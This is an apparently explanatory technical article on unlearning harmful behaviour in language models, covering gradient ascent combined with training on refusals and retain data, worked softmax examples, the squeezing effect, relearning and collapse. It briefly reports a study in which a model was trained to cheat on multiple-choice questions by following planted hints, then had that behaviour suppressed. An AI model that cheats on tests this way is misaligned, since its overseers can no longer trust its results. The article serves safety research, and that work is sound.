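# Combining Gradient Ascent Unlearning with Training on Preferred Responses, and the Risk of Collapse

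## The method and the terms it uses

Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, and some of what they learn is unwanted, such as instructions for crimes, abuse, private details and confident falsehoods. Machine unlearning is the family of methods for removing such material from a trained model without the expense of training a new one. Gradient ascent, one of the simplest, runs the ordinary training procedure with the sign reversed, so that unwanted responses become less likely. Developers often combine it with ordinary training on preferred responses, partly to give the model something better to produce and partly because too much gradient ascent alone can leave a model unable to write sensible text about anything.

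### Prediction, loss and gradient

Language models work by next-token prediction: given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes a raw score for each token, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If *x* is the prompt, *y* the response and θ the model's weights, meaning the adjustable numbers that training changes, then the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on those before it:

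$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{|y|} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is low when the model would readily produce the response and high when it would not:

$$L(x, y; \theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss cannot fall below zero, but it has no upper limit. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) adds up the loss over the response, while *TOFU* (2024), a widely used unlearning benchmark built on 200 invented authors, divides that sum by the response's length. Loss weights and learning rates therefore do not carry over directly from one paper to another. Both papers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum. Yao and colleagues found training on the response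 alone much more effective than training on the prompt and response together.

The gradient, written ∇L, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a model, takes a small step against the gradient and makes the response more likely:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(x, y; \theta)$$

Gradient ascent takes the step with the gradient and makes the response less likely:

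$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla L(x, y; \theta)$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Some papers describe this step as maximising the loss and others as minimising its negative, which is the same operation.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that ascent sends the model along a new path and leaves most of its internal representations intact. Yao and colleagues instead describe ascent roughly as undoing the earlier training, from which it differs only by a change of sign. The arithmetic favours the survey's view, because a true reversal would retrace the original steps from last to first, whereas ascent starts from the finished weights and takes new steps on a few chosen examples.

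### Three sets of examples

Suppose someone asks a model how to get into a neighbour's house without a key, and the model responds with a working guide to picking the lock. The developer wants the model to refuse. Three kinds of training example are relevant here.

The forget set holds prompts paired with the responses the developer wants the model to stop giving, here the question and the lock-picking guide. A preferred response is what the model should give instead to the same kind of prompt, such as "I can't help you enter someone else's home," perhaps with a suggestion to call a locksmith if the house is the user's own. The retain set holds ordinary prompts and responses, such as "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" and "Mercury", and is meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

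Descent steering is training on preferred responses by gradient descent. It changes the model's weights and adds nothing at run time. In the field, "steering" can also mean adding vectors to a model's internal activations while it runs.

The right result on the forget set depends on why the developer wants the material removed. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two goals for image classifiers. If a person has asked a company to delete their data, the model's error on that data should rise only to the level of a model that was never trained on it, because an unusually high error could reveal that the data had been used. If the goal is to remove a bias, the error should be as high as possible.

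Harmful responses are closer to the bias case. Yao and colleagues point out that the forget examples need not come from the model's training data, and that the model need not have written the unwanted responses. The examples represent the general concept of harmfulness, so the training has to generalize to prompts outside the set. If the model refuses the question about the neighbour's door but still explains how to open the neighbour's car, it has not learned what the developer intended.

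### The combined objective

With all three kinds of example to hand, a developer can train on a single weighted sum. The aim is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -a\,L_{\text{forget}} + b\,L_{\text{preferred}} + c\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

where each *L* is the average cross-entropy loss over the examples in question and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights of zero or more that the developer chooses. The minus sign turns descent into ascent for the forget set only. Each training step is then

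$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\left(a\nabla L_{\text{forget}} - b\nabla L_{\text{preferred}} - c\nabla L_{\text{retain}}\right)$$

In the example, the *a* term makes the lock-picking guide less likely, the *b* term makes the refusal more likely, and the *c* term keeps "Mercury" likely. The forget and preferred terms act on the same harmful prompt. The retain term acts on different prompts, so it cannot teach the model how to respond to the harmful one.

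Many methods replace the retain loss with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before the training. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_{v} p_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, so the KL penalty compares the model's full next-token distribution with the reference model's. Cross-entropy on the retain set depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the written answer.

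In methods described as "ascent plus descent", the descent is usually on the retain set rather than on preferred responses. Shankar and colleagues group a class of methods under the heading "gradient ascent and descent approaches", and the update they give ascends on the forget set and descends on the retain set, with a separate step size for each. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the methods it tests as having two objectives, removing the forget set and preserving general utility. The general formula in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has only a forget term and a weighted retention term. In all of these, *b* is zero. The developer has specified what the model should stop doing and what it should keep doing, but not what it should do when someone asks about the neighbour's door.

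Some researchers deliberately leave out the preferred term. Preferred responses cost money because people usually have to write them, while unwanted ones can be collected from user complaints and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad output. Yao and colleagues argue that a developer with a small budget should first stop harmful output, and should accept blank or nonsensical replies to harmful prompts when no better response has been supplied. Their method for unlearning harmful behaviour has a middle term, but it trains on random responses taken from ordinary data, which are harmless but don't answer the question.

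*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong option, then compared several ways of suppressing the behavior. The method it labels "gradient ascent" raises the loss on the cheating responses and lowers it on questions without hints. This method uses no examples of hinted questions answered honestly, although the paper used a thousand of them in a separate method, ordinary fine-tuning. The gradient ascent result therefore applies to ascent plus retention, and the paper does not test the three-term objective.

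Other methods omit gradient ascent. *TOFU* includes a baseline that trains on the retain set and on the forget set's questions, with each answer replaced by one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer". Both *TOFU* and *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) call this preference optimization, although it uses ordinary gradient descent and doesn't compare a better response with a worse one. The table compares the main variants.

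| Method | Forget term (*a*) | Preferred term (*b*) | Retain term (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient difference | Yes | No | Cross-entropy |
| KL minimisation | Yes | No | KL to the reference model |
| "I do not know" training in *TOFU* | No | Yes | Cross-entropy |
| Yao and colleagues | Yes | Random responses instead | KL to the reference model |
| Full objective | Yes | Yes | Either |

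### Where the method came from

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), which preceded the ascent methods, used ordinary likelihood training to reduce toxic language, repetition and unwanted sentiment in GPT-2. The algorithm samples text from the model, scores each sample with a reward function, and sorts the samples into bands from worst to best. It then trains the model on all of them, with a special token at the front of the input to mark the band and a KL penalty to keep the model near its original state. The model thus learns to associate toxic text with the lowest-band token, and at test time the user supplies the highest-band token. On prompts from a standard toxicity test, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.520 to 0.035. Fluency fell only slightly, with perplexity (lower is more fluent) rising from 11.31 to 12.47. Quark already had a source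 of good examples and a penalty on drift, both of which later ascent methods had to add back.

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied ascent to language models a few months later. They took GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, picked 200-token passages that an attacker could extract from them, and negated the training loss on those passages, without adding a retain term or a term for preferred responses. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had never seen. Across nine classification benchmarks and four dialogue tasks, they reported little or no damage in the larger models, and scores on one language benchmark rose. But trying to forget many passages at once degraded the models substantially, and splitting the passages into chunks and forgetting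 them one after another reduced the harm. These runs were short, used small sets of passages and had a definite stopping point, so they were a milder use of ascent than trying to remove a broad habit such as helping with crimes.

Gradient ascent on the forget set combined with gradient descent on the retain set is usually called gradient difference. *TOFU* mistakenly attributes it to Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, and later papers repeat the attribution, including Kulkarni, Goharian and Frieder (2025), in *GUIR at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, and *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026). Liu, Liu and Stone's paper does not contain this loss. It concerns image classifiers that learn a series of tasks, and its method puts any task the user may later withdraw into a separate temporary network, which the system deletes to forget the task. The paper even argues against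 raising the error on forgotten data, because abnormally poor performance reveals the deletion.

Kurmanji and colleagues gave an early explicit statement of the pair. They fine-tuned image classifiers on retain and forget data together, negating the gradient for the forget data, and called this NegGrad+ to distinguish it from a weaker baseline that used only the forget set. While developing their main method, they had also seen why a retain term was necessary. When they pushed a classifier's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set alone, its performance on the retained images deteriorated too.

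### Utility, relearning and collapse

Utility is performance on the tasks that the training was not meant to change. Researchers measure it in different ways. *TOFU* takes the harmonic mean of nine scores, three each for the invented authors the model should still remember, real authors, and general facts about the world. This mean falls close to zero if any one score does, even if the other eight are high.

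Relearning is the return of a removed behaviour or fact after further training. Companies and users often fine-tune a model after its release, so a behaviour that was absent during testing may come back later. He and colleagues check for relearning in two ways: by training the treated model again on the data that first caused the behaviour, and by training it on unrelated reasoning problems.

Collapse is a breakdown into repetition, blank output or nonsense, on ordinary prompts as well as harmful ones. Yao and colleagues trained a model with plain ascent, and after about a thousand batches it answered a question about which language Europeans speak by printing "### Answer:" over and over. A model may also lose utility without collapsing, by writing fluent sentences but getting more facts wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues use "catastrophic collapse" to mean the complete degradation of a model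 under ascent. The phrase also appears in the full title of *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced the NPO loss. This loss lowers the probability of unwanted responses, but its effect weakens as that probability falls below the reference model's.

"Model collapse" has a separate, better-known meaning, in which models trained on text that earlier models wrote, often over several generations, accumulate errors and lose the rarer kinds of text. *Position* (2025) found at least eight definitions of this kind of collapse in use, some of which conflict within a single paper. *Context Collapse* (2026) sets out several, from any worsening caused by synthetic data to the loss or blurring of whole portions of the real data's distribution, which is the sense closest to a loss of diversity.

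The causes and remedies also differ. Collapse from synthetic data can happen even when every model in the chain minimises its loss in the normal way, because the fault lies in the data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) showed in a simple statistical model that collapse always follows when the training data is entirely synthetic, and that mixing in enough real data can limit the drift. Collapse from ascent can happen within a single short run on human-written text, because the training itself pushes the loss upward.

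## What one training step does to the probabilities

Both parts of the combined objective change the model's output probabilities through the logits. The effect of one update on one token is simple enough to calculate by hand, and the calculation shows what each part contributes and where the combination falls short.

### From the loss to the logits

The model converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

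$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Let A be the next token of an unwanted response. Its loss is −log *p*<sub>A</sub>, which equals −*z*<sub>A</sub> plus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_A} = -(1-p_A), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq A)$$

Gradient ascent moves each logit in the direction of its derivative:

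$$\Delta z_A = -\eta(1-p_A), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,p_i$$

A's logit therefore falls by the step size η times one minus A's probability. Every other logit rises by η times its token's probability, so the logit of a likely alternative rises a lot and that of an unlikely one barely changes. Descent on a preferred token C reverses the signs, so C's logit rises by η(1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>) and every other logit falls by η*p*<sub>i</sub>.

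Each new probability is the old one multiplied by *e* raised to the change in its logit, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

### A four-token example

This example returns to the earlier question about getting into a neighbour's house without a key, and assumes the model has only four possible first tokens. A starts the lock-picking guide in the forget set, B starts a different break-in guide outside the forget set, C starts a refusal, and D starts nonsense. The table gives their probabilities before training and after one update with step size 1, applied directly to the logits. Some rows do not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.

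| Update | A (harmful) | B (harmful variant) | C (refusal) | D (nonsense) | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Ascent on A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| Descent on C | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.74 |

Ascent on A changes the four logits by −0.40, +0.30, +0.05 and +0.05. A loses 0.16 of probability and B gains nine-tenths of that, so the chance of a harmful opening hardly changes. The refusal and the nonsense, C and D, remain equally likely because the update contains no information about which of them the developer would prefer.

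Descent on C changes the logits of A, B, C and D by −0.60, −0.30, +0.95 and −0.05. The probability of C, the refusal, more than triples, and A's probability falls almost as much as it did under ascent. B and D become slightly more likely even though their logits fall, because A loses slightly more probability than C gains.

When the developer applies both updates with equal weight, the probability terms cancel. Write **p** for the list of four probabilities, and **e**<sub>A</sub> for a list with a one in A's place and zeros elsewhere. Then

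$$\Delta \mathbf{z} = \eta(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{e}_A) - \eta(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{e}_C) = \eta(\mathbf{e}_C - \mathbf{e}_A)$$

The update lowers A's logit by 1, raises C's by 1, and leaves the other two unchanged. B's probability still rises from 0.30 to 0.42, because the softmax denominator shrinks by 29 per cent, which gives every token whose logit didn't change a larger share.

B is now the most likely of the four tokens, so a model that always chose its most likely token would have switched from one break-in guide to another. Ascent and descent have met the objective, which doesn't include B. The developer can add B to the forget set, which requires anticipating it, or can give descent more weight than ascent. With weights *a* for ascent and *b* for descent, a term (*a* − *b*)**p** is left over, which raises the likely tokens when *a* is larger and lowers them, including B, when *b* is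 larger.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026), which is about confining unlearning to the parts of a response that need it, describes the same problem with synonyms. It reasons that ascent leaves the ratios among the other tokens unchanged, so the freed probability spreads in proportion to what each already had. This is an approximation that makes ascent look better than it is. B starts out six times as likely as the refusal, and after one exact step of ascent on A it is 7.7 times as likely.

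### The argument for ascent, and for a second response

Yao and colleagues defend ascent because it is direct. In their example, someone asks an unaligned model how to hurt people, and the most likely next tokens are the names of weapons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human judgements of its output, would need many rounds of good and bad examples to make those tokens less likely than the helpful ones. Ascent lowers their probability directly. Yao and colleagues concede that ascent doesn't show the model what a good answer is, but they consider it an almost guaranteed way to stop the bad ones.

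The four-token example supports this only in part. Ascent on A lowers its logit by 1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>, and descent on any other token lowers it by *p*<sub>A</sub>. Once A's probability exceeds one half, descent on another token lowers A's logit more than ascent does. In this example, descent lowers it by 0.60 and ascent by 0.40, and A's probability ends up nearly the same either way.

Ascent and descent together also need two gradient calculations. A developer who used both on C, one after the other, would reach 0.29, 0.23, 0.41 and 0.06. The refusal would then be the most likely token, and the chance of a harmful opening would be 0.52, compared with 0.74 for ascent and descent together. RLHF is a longer procedure and needs more compute than plain descent on a written refusal, so this does not refute what Yao and colleagues say about RLHF. But the example supports adding a preferred response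 to ascent much more strongly than it supports adding ascent to a preferred response.

Yao and colleagues also explain why ascent benefits from a second response. Let **g**<sub>f</sub> be the gradient of the loss on the unwanted response and **g**<sub>s</sub> the gradient of the loss on the second one, given the same prompt. To a first approximation, a small step of ascent alone raises the unwanted response's loss by

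$$\Delta L_f \approx \eta\,\|\mathbf{g}_f\|^2$$

and a step that also descends on the second response raises it by

$$\Delta L_f \approx \eta\,\|\mathbf{g}_f\|^2 - \eta\,\mathbf{g}_f \cdot \mathbf{g}_s$$

The first expression is never negative, but it is tiny when the gradient is small. The second response helps whenever the dot product of the two gradients is negative, meaning that they point in broadly opposite directions. Yao and colleagues hoped that some of their random responses would have such gradients by chance. The same algebra applies when the second response is a refusal.

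In the example, the squared length of A's gradient is 0.255 and its dot product with C's gradient is −0.195, so the approximation predicts that A's loss will rise by 0.26 under ascent and by 0.45 under the pair. The actual rises are 0.31 and 0.65. The approximation ranks the two correctly but underestimates both, because it is accurate only for small steps and a step of 1 is large.

The analysis matters most when the model is nearly certain of the unwanted token. Suppose there are only two tokens, A with probability 0.99 and the refusal with probability 0.01. One step of ascent on A lowers its probability from 0.9900 to 0.9898, while one step of descent on the refusal lowers it to 0.93. The dot product shrinks in proportion to A's gradient, not to its square, so the refusal supplies nearly all of the movement. When A is unlikely, ascent supplies nearly all of the push on A's logit. With equal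 weights, the two pushes on A always add up to exactly η, whatever A's probability. This constant push is useful at the start of training but becomes a hazard if the steps continue after A's probability is close to zero.

Yao and colleagues' other reason is to keep the model coherent. A model can stop giving an answer because it has lost that answer or because it can no longer write connected text. They want the first outcome, and they argue that training on a grammatical response, even an irrelevant one, makes the second less likely. The example is consistent with this, since ascent alone leaves the refusal and the nonsense equally likely, whereas any update that includes descent on C makes the refusal 2.7 times as likely as the nonsense.

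### The squeezing effect

So far, the unwanted token has been the model's most probable one. Gradient ascent has worse effects on responses that the model would rarely produce. Forget sets also contain such responses, because developers can collect them from other models or from people.

Suppose D opens an unlikely harmful response, and we apply one step of ascent to it. D's probability falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and A's rises from 0.60 to 0.70. A's gain is more than twice D's loss, and the rest comes from B, which drops to 0.26, and the refusal, which drops to 0.03. The step has made the main harmful response more likely and the refusal less likely.

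*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) uses the name "squeezing effect" for how gradient ascent on one label's loss shifts probability among the others. Ren and Sutherland prove that, in a softmax classifier where only the last layer changes, ascent always lowers the target label's probability and always raises that of the most likely other label. The remaining labels all rise equally if the starting distribution is flat, but if it is sharply peaked, nearly all of them fall and the top label gains the probability they lose. The effect is stronger when the target label is less likely and when the step is larger.

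A small-step approximation, which follows from the logit update above, accounts for these patterns. When ascent acts on a token *y*, the log-probability of any other token *i* changes by roughly

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \eta\Big(p_i + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

The last sum measures how peaked the distribution is. It equals one when a single token has all the probability and is close to zero when thousands share it evenly. Another token gains probability only if its own probability plus the target's exceeds this sum, which is 0.455 in the example. Ascent on A raises every other token because A's probability, 0.60, is already larger than the sum. If the target is D, at 0.05, only A gains.

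Language models usually have peaked distributions, since only a few of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary make sense at any point. Ren and Sutherland simulated a 50-label classifier that gave most of its probability to labels 5 to 11. When they applied gradient ascent to label 11, the most probable label, its probability moved to labels 6, 9 and 10. When they applied it to label 42, which had a probability of about one in 100,000, label 11's probability rose sharply and every other label's fell, including those of 6, 9 and 10.

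Ren and Sutherland's evidence from language models comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. They fine-tuned models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 such pairs and tracked the probability of many kinds of response. The rejected responses became less likely, as intended, but so did the preferred responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences. The lost probability went to the model's most likely token at each position, and the total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long preference training.

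They then tested the explanation with a counterintuitive remedy. Before DPO, they trained a model on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so that DPO would no longer push down on unlikely text. The extra training made the model slightly worse at first, winning 47 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary pipeline. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 per cent with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge and 60 per cent with Claude 3 Haiku. Other responses also lost probability more slowly, as the theory predicts.

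Another way to limit the side effects of the downward push is to pair it with an upward push on a preferred response. Ren and Sutherland note that the upward push cancels these side effects when both responses follow the same prompt. In the example, adding descent on C to the ascent on D brings the probability of the refusal to 0.13, compared with 0.03 under ascent alone, and A falls to 0.57 instead of rising to 0.70. This is the best theoretical argument for giving the model a preferred response to the harmful prompt itself. Descent on a retain set, as in gradient difference, cannot produce the cancellation because it acts on other prompts.

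Later work has looked for the effect in unlearning and in other kinds of models. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tracked probabilities under ascent and NPO and found that both methods at first raised the probability of responses that were already likely. Many of these were paraphrases of the text being unlearned, which correspond to token B. The pattern persisted under NPO but later broke down under ascent as the model deteriorated.

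Ren and Sutherland's finding that paraphrases of rejected responses became less likely is only an apparent contradiction. ChatGPT wrote those paraphrases, and they were not the model's own most likely responses, so the squeezing effect would lower their probability too.

None of these papers concludes that developers should stop training models to make some responses less likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that are already unlikely but still receive a large gradient because DPO does not damp it enough. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), restates the theory and likewise attributes the problem to improperly applied gradient ascent. A forget set drawn from the model's own frequent responses should therefore do less damage than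 one collected elsewhere.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the upward and downward halves of DPO and measured how far each moved a model toward the responses it finally gave. On held-out prompts similar to the training data, the upward half accounted for most of the movement and the downward half had no clear effect. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, the downward half began to affect the responses later in training. The first finding matches the example, where descent accounts for nearly all of the fall in harm. The second suggests that ascent may help on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, which a calculation on a single prompt could not show, although DPO's downward push is weaker and better controlled than raw ascent.

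### From one token to whole responses

The "C up, A down" result holds only where the two responses share everything that came before. During training, the model predicts each token from the written response so far, not from its own earlier guesses. The lock-picking guide and the refusal therefore have the same context at the first token where they differ. From the next token onward, the guide's context includes the beginning of a lock-picking guide, and the refusal has no token in that context to cancel the side effects of ascent. If a 200-token guide differs from the refusal at its first token, the cancellation happens at that token but not at the other 199.

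The size of the push also varies from token to token. At step size 1, ascent lowers the logit of a token with probability 0.99 by only 0.01, and that of a token with probability 0.01 by 0.99. Ascent therefore pushes hardest on the guide's least expected words, where squeezing is strongest, and these are not necessarily the dangerous ones. Lowering the probability of "the" or "then" in a guide to picking locks does little for safety. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) assumes that only a small subset of a response's tokens carries a useful signal for forgetting and that the rest mostly add noise, so it gives the critical tokens more weight.

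A further limit is that training changes weights, not logits, and every prompt uses the same weights. Ren and Sutherland break the effect of one update into three factors:

$$\Delta \log p(x_o) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

Here *x*<sub>u</sub> is the prompt in the training example, *y*<sub>u</sub> is its response, and *x*<sub>o</sub> is any prompt whose predictions we want to track. 𝒢 is the gradient with respect to the logits, which is the part calculated in the four-token example. 𝒦 measures how similarly the weights affect the two prompts' logits, and 𝒜 converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The four-token example in effect sets 𝒦 to one for the prompt itself and ignores every other prompt. In the paper's simplest demonstration, training a network to label an image as a 4 also makes it more likely to label a similar-looking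 9 as a 4.

Language models show the same spillover. When Ren and Sutherland trained models on preferred responses alone, a good answer to one training question also became steadily more probable as an answer to a different question. They suggest this may cause some hallucinations. By the same reasoning, a refusal learned from a question about the neighbour's door may spread to a question about the user's own door. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one prompt on another stays fairly stable during training, and they leave the full interaction of upward and downward pushes to future work.

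Sharing could also help with B. If the model represents the two break-in guides in similar ways, ascent on one may also lower the probability of the other. Unlearning needs some effect of this kind to generalize beyond the forget set. The four-token example can't show this effect because it treats the logits as independent.

The example also cannot show which token ends up most likely. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, examined the first token that models predicted after ascent-based unlearning of hazardous biology. The distributions were extremely peaked, as the squeezing effect would suggest, but the peaks were often at rare or irrelevant tokens. A single step on the logits favours tokens that were already likely, so the shift to rare ones must come from something else, such as the shared weights or the accumulation of many steps.

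## The 2023 experiment that combined the two objectives

Yao and colleagues published the first full recipe for using gradient ascent and ordinary descent together on harmful prompts. At a 2023 workshop, they called their work the first to explore unlearning in large language models. They later changed this to "among the first", which is fairer, since Jang and colleagues had used ascent on memorized passages a year earlier. Yao and colleagues were new in targeting a broad behavior instead of particular passages, and in training on substitute responses and ordinary text in the same run. Their models are small and long out of date, but later papers still use the recipe as a baseline, often under the name LLMU.

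### The three losses

Each training step is

$$\theta_{t+1} \leftarrow \theta_t - \epsilon_1 \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{fgt}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{rdn}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{nor}}$$

where the three ε values play the role of the weights *a*, *b* and *c* in the combined objective. The forget loss is the negated cross-entropy on the harmful responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fgt}} = -\sum_{(x,\,y) \in D_{\text{fgt}}} L(x, y; \theta_t)$$

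The random-response loss pairs the same harmful prompts with sentences that have nothing to do with them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rdn}} = \sum_{x \in D_{\text{fgt}}} \frac{1}{|Y_{\text{rdn}}|} \sum_{y \in Y_{\text{rdn}}} L(x, y; \theta_t)$$

ByteDance's *LLM Unlearning* (2023), the code released with the paper, draws five such sentences for each batch from the answers in TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that people often get wrong. The random responses are therefore grammatical and mostly harmless, but some are false because the pool includes the answers that the dataset marks as incorrect. In a variant, Yao and colleagues replaced the random responses with the fixed sentence "I can't assist it." This is a preferred response, so the variant is an early case of the full three-term objective.

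The third loss is a KL penalty that holds the model's answers to ordinary prompts near those of the original model θ<sub>o</sub>:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nor}} = \sum_{(x,\,y) \in D_{\text{nor}}} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_o}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, p_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

KL divergence is not symmetric, and Yao and colleagues chose the forward direction, which weights each token by its probability under the original model. RLHF normally uses the reverse direction, where the weights come from the model in training.

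If the original model gives two good openings a probability of 0.5 each, and training moves them to 0.99 and 0.01, forward KL is 1.61 and reverse KL is 0.64. If the second opening falls to one in a million, forward KL rises to 6.2, while reverse KL stays below 0.7. Forward KL therefore penalizes the model heavily for losing anything the original would readily have written. Yao and colleagues also tried plain cross-entropy on the ordinary data and found that it did not preserve normal performance well.

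### Models, data and scoring

The experiments used OPT-1.3B and OPT-2.7B, two open models from Meta, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Yao and colleagues chose the base version of Llama 2 because Meta had already aligned the chat version. They trained the base version with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights frozen.

The forget set came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels, and the code keeps only the answers labelled unsafe. The ordinary data came from TruthfulQA. The unlearning runs lasted 1,000 batches of one or two harmful examples each, so each run used at most about 2,000 harmful answers.

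Yao and colleagues then tested each model on three groups of 200 prompts: harmful prompts used in training, harmful prompts the model had not seen, and TruthfulQA questions. A moderation model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF judged which answers were harmful. They measured diversity as the share of a text's tokens that are unique, and fluency as its perplexity under the original model. They did not report fluency when more than 80 per cent of the output repeated a single character. For ordinary questions, they used a reward model to score the answers' quality and a separate measure to compare the answers with the original model's.

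A blank answer counts as harmless in this experiment, so a broken model can have a very low harmful rate. The experiment tests utility only on TruthfulQA, the same dataset used for the KL penalty, so the utility result is weak evidence of how well the model keeps other abilities, such as summarizing or writing code.

### Training with ascent alone

Yao and colleagues combined the two objectives partly because they had seen gradient ascent alone fail on OPT-1.3B. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful answers had passed 60, but the model still gave harmful answers, such as an insult when asked for insults about someone's hair. After about 1,000 batches, it printed only blanks for the same prompts.

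The code averages this loss over the tokens in each answer. If the reported figure is also an average, a typical token of the harmful answers in the forget set had a probability of about 10<sup>−26</sup>. The model could still give other harmful answers, like token B in the four-token example.

Yao and colleagues note that in classifiers, a high loss on the forget set often indicates that unlearning has worked. It did not in this experiment, so they kept training for three to five times as many batches after the loss had jumped. The code includes a setting meant to stop the run when the harmful loss reaches 100, but it compares that limit with the negated loss, which cannot rise above zero. The run therefore ends only at the step limit.

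By 1,000 batches the damage had spread to ordinary prompts, though unevenly. Yao and colleagues included answers to three ordinary prompts in an earlier version of the paper, and only the answer about European languages was pure repetition. The other two were fluent but false, and one put China's population at more than half of the world's total.

The main results come from runs of the same length with the KL penalty added. Those models mostly answered ordinary questions in sentences, which is the paper's best evidence that the penalty works.

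### Why the formats have to match

The penalty's effect also depends on the kind of ordinary text it uses. Suppose the forget set contains questions and answers, and the ordinary data contains only passages from novels. The model can then satisfy both objectives by printing blanks whenever the prompt looks like a question. It would pass a test on harmful questions and a test on continuing novels, but fail on every ordinary question.

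Yao and colleagues found that when the formats differed a lot, the model could learn this kind of shortcut without unlearning the concept. They therefore paired harmful questions with questions from TruthfulQA. In a separate experiment on removing a Harry Potter novel, they took the ordinary text from BookCorpus, a collection of other books. The share of attempts that extracted text from the novel fell from 81 per cent to zero on Llama 2, and the quality score for continuing other books hardly changed. The smallest model continued passages from the novel by repeating the word "Harry".

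Giving both datasets the same format removes one shortcut the model could take, but others remain. A third experiment tried to reduce false answers. Its forget set contained wrong answers to deliberately misleading questions, and TruthfulQA again served as the ordinary data. Both datasets consist of questions, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the model only has to learn which kind to answer and which kind not to answer. On unseen misleading questions, ascent cut OPT-1.3B's rate of false answers from 60 to 9 per cent, but its output diversity fell to 0.012.

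The raw samples from Llama 2 also indicate that the rate of false answers fell mostly because the model stopped answering. It printed blanks for harmless trivia about soap operas and footballers, and also when asked where the Pilgrims first landed, one of the ordinary questions it was supposed to keep answering.

### Results on OPT-1.3B

The table shows the main results for the smallest model. All three trained versions include the KL penalty, so the ascent row shows the effect of ascent and retention together. Diversity is measured on the harmful prompts used in training.

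| Training | Harmful answers, trained prompts | Harmful answers, new prompts | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 53% | 0.787 |
| Ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.118 |
| Ascent and random answers | 6% | 7% | 0.832 |
| Ascent and "I can't assist it." | 1% | 3% | 0.864 |

The fall in harmful answers to new prompts matters most because it shows that about 2,000 examples were enough to change how the model responds to harmful questions in general. Fine-tuning on BookCorpus without a forget set left 34.5 per cent of answers harmful in both groups.

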